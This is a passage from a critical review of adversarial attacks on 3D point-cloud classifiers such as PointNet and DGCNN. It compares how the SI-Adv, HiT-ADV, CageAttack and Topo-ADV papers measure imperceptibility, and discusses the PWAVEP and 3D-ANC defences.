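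The attack and its six rivals all succeeded on every shape in ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part against PointNet, DGCNN and PointConv, so the comparison between them depends on how visible their changes are. Tang and colleagues used six measures of visibility: the l2 norm, the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, a curvature measure, GeoA3's regularity score and the earth mover's distance (EMD). EMD pairs every point of one cloud with a different point of the other so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. On PointNet with ModelNet40, the new attack had the best value on all six measures.

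However, these results don't test the argument about the surface. If displacement hardly matters, an attack should be able to make longer moves as long as it stays on the surface. Instead, adding the pull halved both the l2 norm, from 0.719 to 0.366, and the Chamfer distance, so a viewer who cared only about displacement would also prefer the results with the pull.

### Deforming the complicated parts

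HiT-ADV, which Jung and colleagues tested as HiT, takes the opposite approach and deforms the surface. In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) reason that people know what a smooth surface should look like but can't easily spot changes to a complicated one. This is a 3D version of visual masking, with irregular shape in place of texture. They present this as an intuition and report no test with viewers.

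HiT-ADV gives every point two scores and adds them. The first measures how much the point contributes to the correct classification. The second is the standard deviation of the curvature estimates around the point, which is high where the curvature varies. Every point on a sphere has a second score of zero because the sphere's curvature is constant. The joint between a chair's leg and its seat would score much higher.

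The attack divides the cloud into regions, takes the highest-scoring point in each as a candidate, and keeps the best candidates as centres. It then moves each centre i by some δᵢ, and every other point moves by a weighted average of these:

p′ = p + (w₁δ₁ + … + wₘδₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ), with wᵢ = exp(−‖cᵢ − p‖₂² / 2σᵢ²),

where cᵢ is the position of centre i and σᵢ controls how far its influence reaches. Suppose one centre rises by 0.05 and another stays still. A point with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 rises by 0.04. Its neighbours have nearly the same weights and rise by nearly the same amount, so no single point sticks out.

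Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, a point far from every centre still moves about as much as the centre with the largest weight there, so the deformation is not confined to complicated areas. With only one centre, the whole object would shift. Flat areas stay in place only if the centres that influence them barely move.

HiT-ADV limits the deformation with three penalties. The first penalises large moves of the centres and also narrow bumps, the second matches the reach of each centre to the complexity of the surface, and the third is the two-way Chamfer distance. The attack succeeded on all shapes from ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, against PointNet and DGCNN.

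Lou and colleagues scored visibility with three measures. The curvature standard deviation distance (CSD) compares HiT-ADV's own complexity score before and after the change. The uniformity score measures how evenly the points are spread, and the KNN distance measures the gaps between neighbours. On PointNet with ModelNet40, HiT-ADV had a CSD of 0.47, about half the 0.95 of the next best attack, Xiang's. But CSD favours HiT-ADV, which includes a penalty based on the same quantity. Without that penalty, its CSD rose to 0.88. GeoA3's regularity score favoured GeoA3 in the same way.

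### Moving a cage around the object

*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (July 2025) introduced CageAttack, which surrounds the object with a coarse mesh and moves the corners of the mesh instead of the points. The cage starts as a sphere of triangles. The attack splits the triangles where the object is most curved or has the most points, then pulls the cage close to the surface. Each point's position is a weighted average of the cage's corners:

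p = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₘcₘ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weights stay fixed during the attack. If a corner with a weight of 0.5 moves by 0.10, the point moves by 0.05.

CageAttack can make fairly large changes to a shape because the result only has to look natural and non-suspicious. SI-Adv's result is meant to be indistinguishable from the original, so distance from the original is a suitable measure for SI-Adv but not for CageAttack. For example, a slightly wider bottle may be far from the original point cloud and still look like an ordinary bottle.

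The attack fooled six networks, including PointNet, DGCNN and Mamba3D (2024), on all ModelNet40 shapes. The tests also covered ShapeNet Part and the real scans of ScanObjectNN. The smooth deformations fooled other networks much more often than HiT-ADV's did. Of the point clouds made to fool PointNet, 68.6% also fooled DGCNN, compared with 11.1% for HiT-ADV.

### Changing loops and voids

Topo-ADV (April 2026) tries to alter an object's topological features, which are its separate pieces, its loops (such as the handle of a mug) and its enclosed voids (such as the inside of a ball). A cloud of separate points has no loops or voids until the points are joined, so the attack uses persistent homology, which joins points over longer and longer distances and records when each feature appears and disappears.

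Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are each 0.52 from the next. If a disc grows around every point, the discs touch and form a loop at a radius of 0.26 and fill the hole at a radius of 1, so the loop's lifetime is 0.74. If the points slide along the circle until one gap is 0.80 wide, the loop forms at a radius of 0.40 and its lifetime drops to 0.60. The points still lie on the same circle, so a change in lifetime doesn't necessarily mean that the object has gained or lost a hole.

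Topo-ADV combines the margin loss with a term that first shortens and later lengthens these lifetimes, and with penalties on the Chamfer distance, normals, curvature and uneven movement. After each step it removes the part of the move that leaves the tangent plane. On ModelNet40, it fooled PointNet on 99.86% of shapes and DGCNN on 100%. On ShapeNet Part and ScanObjectNN, it fooled both networks on 100% of shapes.

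The ablation in *Topo-ADV* gives little support to the paper's claim that this is evidence that networks are vulnerable to changes in topology. The attack on PointNet succeeded 99.19% of the time with the margin loss alone and 99.09% with the topological term added. The paper also counts any difference in the entropy of the lifetimes as a change in topology, a standard that almost any attack that moves points would probably meet.

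Its claim that the altered clouds are geometrically indistinguishable from the originals is doubtful too. Each point may move up to 0.55, five times the gap between neighbours on the unit sphere. Most points probably move much less, since raising the limit to 1.0 hardly affected the results, but the average Hausdorff distance on ModelNet40 was still 0.23.

### Five papers, five sets of measures

The table lists what each paper tested and how it scored visibility. The success rates are for untargeted attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40.

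| Attack | Datasets | Classifiers | Success | Visibility measures | Human viewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SI-Adv | ModelNet40, ShapeNet Part | PointNet, DGCNN, CurveNet and others | 99.8% | l2, Chamfer, Hausdorff | none reported |
| HiT-ADV | ModelNet40, ShapeNet Part | PointNet, DGCNN | 100% | CSD, uniformity, KNN distance | none reported |
| Point-to-surface field | ModelNet40, ShapeNet Part | PointNet, DGCNN, PointConv | 100% | l2, Chamfer, Hausdorff, regularity, curvature, EMD | none reported |
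| CageAttack | ModelNet40, ShapeNet Part, ScanObjectNN | PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP, PCT, Mamba3D | 100% | CSD, curvature, uniformity, KNN distance, Laplacian smoothness | 10 people |
| Topo-ADV | ModelNet40, ShapeNet Part, ScanObjectNN | PointNet, DGCNN | 99.86% | CSD, uniformity; also l2, Chamfer and Hausdorff in one comparison | none reported |

No measure appears in all five rows, and SI-Adv and HiT-ADV have none in common. The choice of measure affects which attack ranks best. In Lou's comparison of ten attacks on PointNet, Tsai's attack had the best KNN distance, which it was designed to keep low, but the second-worst uniformity. HiT-ADV came first on CSD and uniformity and fourth on KNN distance.

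Even the same measure can give different values in different papers. For GeoA3 on PointNet with ModelNet40, Lou and colleagues report a CSD of 1.71, while *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* reports 0.44. The two papers' uniformity scores and KNN distances for GeoA3 agree to three digits, so different attack settings are unlikely to explain the gap. The two teams may have computed CSD differently.

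Topo-ADV's best result has a similar problem. Its uniformity score on PointNet is 0.012, about 24 times lower than HiT-ADV's 0.288. All the figures for rival attacks exactly match Lou's table, which suggests that Topo-ADV copied them instead of running the attacks again. The uniformity score is computed only from the altered cloud, so a cloud that has barely changed should score about the same as a clean one. All ten rivals scored between 0.28 and 0.39, so Topo-ADV's 0.012 seems more likely to come from a different formula or scale than from a better attack.

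Two distance measures can also rank the same changes in opposite orders, or fail to tell them apart. In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and added changes with an l2 norm of 2 at ten frequencies. Neighbouring points move together at low frequencies and in different directions at high ones. The Chamfer distance was nearly the same at every frequency, but the EMD fell as the frequency rose. Li and colleagues concluded that high-frequency changes are less noticeable.

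A curvature measure would give the opposite result, because it penalises bumps and ignores smooth growth. In Li's pictures, the low-frequency change does distort the shape more, but an l2 norm of 2 is large, equivalent to an average move of about 0.06 for each of 1,024 points. With smaller changes, or on a shaded surface, the bumps might well be easier to see. Neither measure can establish which change is more visible without tests on human viewers.

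### Ten viewers and no detection test

Only CageAttack reports a study with human participants. Ten people looked at the results of five attacks on each of 100 shapes and chose the most plausible result for each shape.

| Attack | Share of choices |
| --- | --- |
| CageAttack | 64.0% |
| HiT-ADV | 20.7% |
| Mani-ADV | 9.3% |
| ε-ISO | 4.5% |
| Iterated gradient attack | 1.5% |

Mani-ADV stretches a flat map of the object's surface, and ε-ISO attacks the surface mesh. If people had chosen at random, each attack would have received about 20% of the choices. The result is good evidence that CageAttack's shapes look more natural than those of these four rivals, though ten people is a small sample and the study left out SI-Adv and GeoA3. People's choices also only partly agree with the naturalness measures, since the paper lists ε-ISO among the three best attacks on those measures but people rarely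 chose it.

Like the GeoA3 study, this one only ranks altered clouds against each other, so it cannot show how often people would notice a change. None of the five papers reports a detection test, in which people try to pick out altered clouds from a mix of altered and clean ones. The closest test is still the 20-person rating test from research on altered training data. The claim that SI-Adv, HiT-ADV or Topo-ADV is imperceptible is therefore based on distance formulas and the researchers' own pictures.

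### Quality measures from compression research

Researchers who compress point clouds have long studied how much distortion viewers will accept. One of their standard measures, the point-to-plane error, counts only the part of a point's movement that is perpendicular to the surface. A point that slides 0.05 along a flat patch has an error of 0, while one that rises 0.05 above it has an error of 0.05. Tang and colleagues consider almost exactly this distinction decisive, but they did not report the point-to-plane error.

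Other measures come closer to human judgement. PointSSIM, which Evangelos Alexiou and Touradj Ebrahimi introduced in 2020, adapts SSIM to point clouds. It computes how much a property such as curvature, the direction of the normals or brightness varies around each point, then compares this value with the value at the nearest point in the other cloud. It divides the difference by the larger value, so a change from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as 0.02 / 0.12, or 0.17. The same absolute change in an area that already varies by 0.50 counts as only 0.04. PointSSIM therefore includes a form of visual masking, similar to the idea behind HiT-ADV.

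PCQM, also from 2020, combines differences in curvature and colour into one score, with weights fitted to people's ratings of distorted clouds. PointSSIM has no such fitted weights, but it was checked against ratings.

None of the five attack papers reports either score. Both would be useful additions but could not replace a study with viewers. The clouds in compression research are usually dense and coloured, often with hundreds of thousands of points, and the damage to them comes from compression. A ModelNet40 cloud has 1,024 points and no colour, so the colour part of PCQM could not be used and its fitted weights would no longer apply. Averaging over all the points would also nearly hide a single spike, as it does in the Chamfer distance.

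### Defences from 2025 and 2026

PWAVEP, the defence that Li and colleagues built on their frequency experiment, cleans a point cloud before the network classifies it. It scores each point by how strongly its high-frequency detail affects the network's loss and how unusual its distance from its neighbours is. It deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and, for the next 9%, removes the frequency band with the strongest effect. The defence needs the network's gradients but no training.

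The table gives accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 shapes.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | PWAVEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | SI-Adv | 0.0% | 63.1% | 75.5% |
| PointNet | HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 66.5% |
| PointNet++ | SI-Adv | 0.9% | 71.1% | 83.7% |
| PointNet++ | HiT-ADV | 0.0% | 70.9% | 82.1% |
| DGCNN | SI-Adv | 0.2% | 61.8% | 74.5% |
| DGCNN | HiT-ADV | 1.3% | 64.6% | 77.0% |

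The PWAVEP defence had a smaller advantage over outlier removal against HiT-ADV than against SI-Adv on all three networks and on CurveNet. This is expected, because HiT-ADV makes neighbouring points move together and so produces less high-frequency noise to remove. PWAVEP lowered accuracy on clean shapes by about one percentage point.

PWAVEP brought back most of the accuracy but hardly restored the original cloud. On PointNet, SI-Adv produced an average Chamfer distance of 0.00058 from the clean shape, and PWAVEP reduced this only to 0.00054. Outlier removal also brought back most of the accuracy, but it raised the distance to 0.0016. A cloud's distance from the original is therefore a poor predictor of whether the network will classify it correctly.

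Li and colleagues did not test PWAVEP against an attacker who knows about it and plans around it. Many image defences failed that kind of test. PWAVEP uses the network's own gradients to find suspicious points, so an attacker might be able to mislead it.

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from SI-Adv's) changes the network's training instead. The team noticed that PointNet's internal features for different classes overlap, so a small change can carry a shape into the wrong class. Their final layer gives each class its own direction and spreads the directions as far apart as possible, which is about 91.5 degrees between any two when there are 40 classes. Training pulls each shape's features towards the direction of its class and pushes them away from the most similar wrong class.

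On ModelNet40, 3D-ANC raised PointNet's accuracy from 18.7% to 53.0% under SI-Adv and from 41.9% to 66.1% under HiT-ADV. An older method that mixes points from two training shapes did better against HiT-ADV, with 73.7%. The 3D-ANC figures include a first step that removes outliers, which alone gave 35.5% under SI-Adv and 51.4% under HiT-ADV.

These numbers can't be set beside PWAVEP's, because the attacks were much weaker. Huang's team limited SI-Adv to changes of 0.08, half the original limit, and HiT-ADV to 0.2, and used 2,048 points per shape. Published results for simple outlier removal on PointNet show how much such settings matter:

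| Tests by | SI-Adv | HiT-ADV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues (SI-Adv) | 97.4% success | not tested |
| Lou and colleagues | 50.2% success | 87.9% success |
| *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* | 47.1% success | 32.9% success |
| Li and colleagues | 63.1% accuracy | 59.6% accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues (3D-ANC) | 35.5% accuracy | 51.4% accuracy |

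Both times a team tested its own attack, the attack survived far better than in most tests by others. Researchers have more reason to look for the settings that make their own attack strongest than to do the same for a rival's. But Jung and colleagues, who developed neither attack, also found that HiT-ADV survived outlier removal well.

Adversarial training on moved points does not seem to help against deformation. When Lou and colleagues attacked a PointNet trained on PGD examples, SI-Adv succeeded 36.2% of the time and HiT-ADV 99.8%. There are no published results for PWAVEP or 3D-ANC against the point-to-surface attack, CageAttack or Topo-ADV.

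### Who looks at a point cloud?

A self-driving car's lidar sends its scans straight to software. Nobody compares them with a clean copy, and in normal operation nobody even looks at them. It is therefore reasonable to ask, as Gilmer and colleagues did about images, why an attacker should care whether the change is visible.

One reply is that people can see the object even if they never see the scan. Lou's team and the CageAttack team both printed altered shapes, scanned them and fooled a network with some of the scans, although neither reports a success rate. To prepare for printing, HiT-ADV samples new points from the surface before each step and rotates, scales and shifts the cloud to make the network as likely as possible to classify it correctly, so any remaining error must come from the shape.

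This reply calls for a different test from the ones in these papers. A passer-by sees a solid, shaded object with no original beside it, so the test should be whether the object looks suspicious on its own. The reply also doesn't justify attacks that only slide points along the surface. If SI-Adv worked perfectly, a print of its result would be identical to the original object, and a new scan would put the points somewhere else. Huang and colleagues suggest combining SI-Adv with lidar spoofing, which uses laser pulses to make the scanner record false points, so there would be no altered object to see.

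Li and colleagues have in mind online shops and virtual fitting rooms, where people look at 3D models. A seller who uploaded an altered model would want it to look normal to customers. But such models usually have colour and texture, which these attacks do not change.

A second reply is that the altered object must keep its true label, because otherwise the network has made no mistake. This requirement matters most for CageAttack and HiT-ADV, which can change the shape itself, and for ModelNet40 classes that look alike, such as desk and table. But it is much weaker than invisibility, since people can still name an obviously damaged object. Asking people to name the altered objects would test whether the labels still hold, but none of the five papers reports doing so.

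The third reply, a practical one, is that points that stand out to a person also tend to be caught by a filter. This is true of the long spikes in the early attacks, but visibility doesn't always predict what a filter will remove. Mani-ADV's deformations are conspicuous, yet 87.0% of its attacks on PointNet survived outlier removal, compared with 13.3% for Xiang's attack, whose changes are mostly tiny. An attacker concerned about filters can therefore learn more by running the filter than by measuring visibility.
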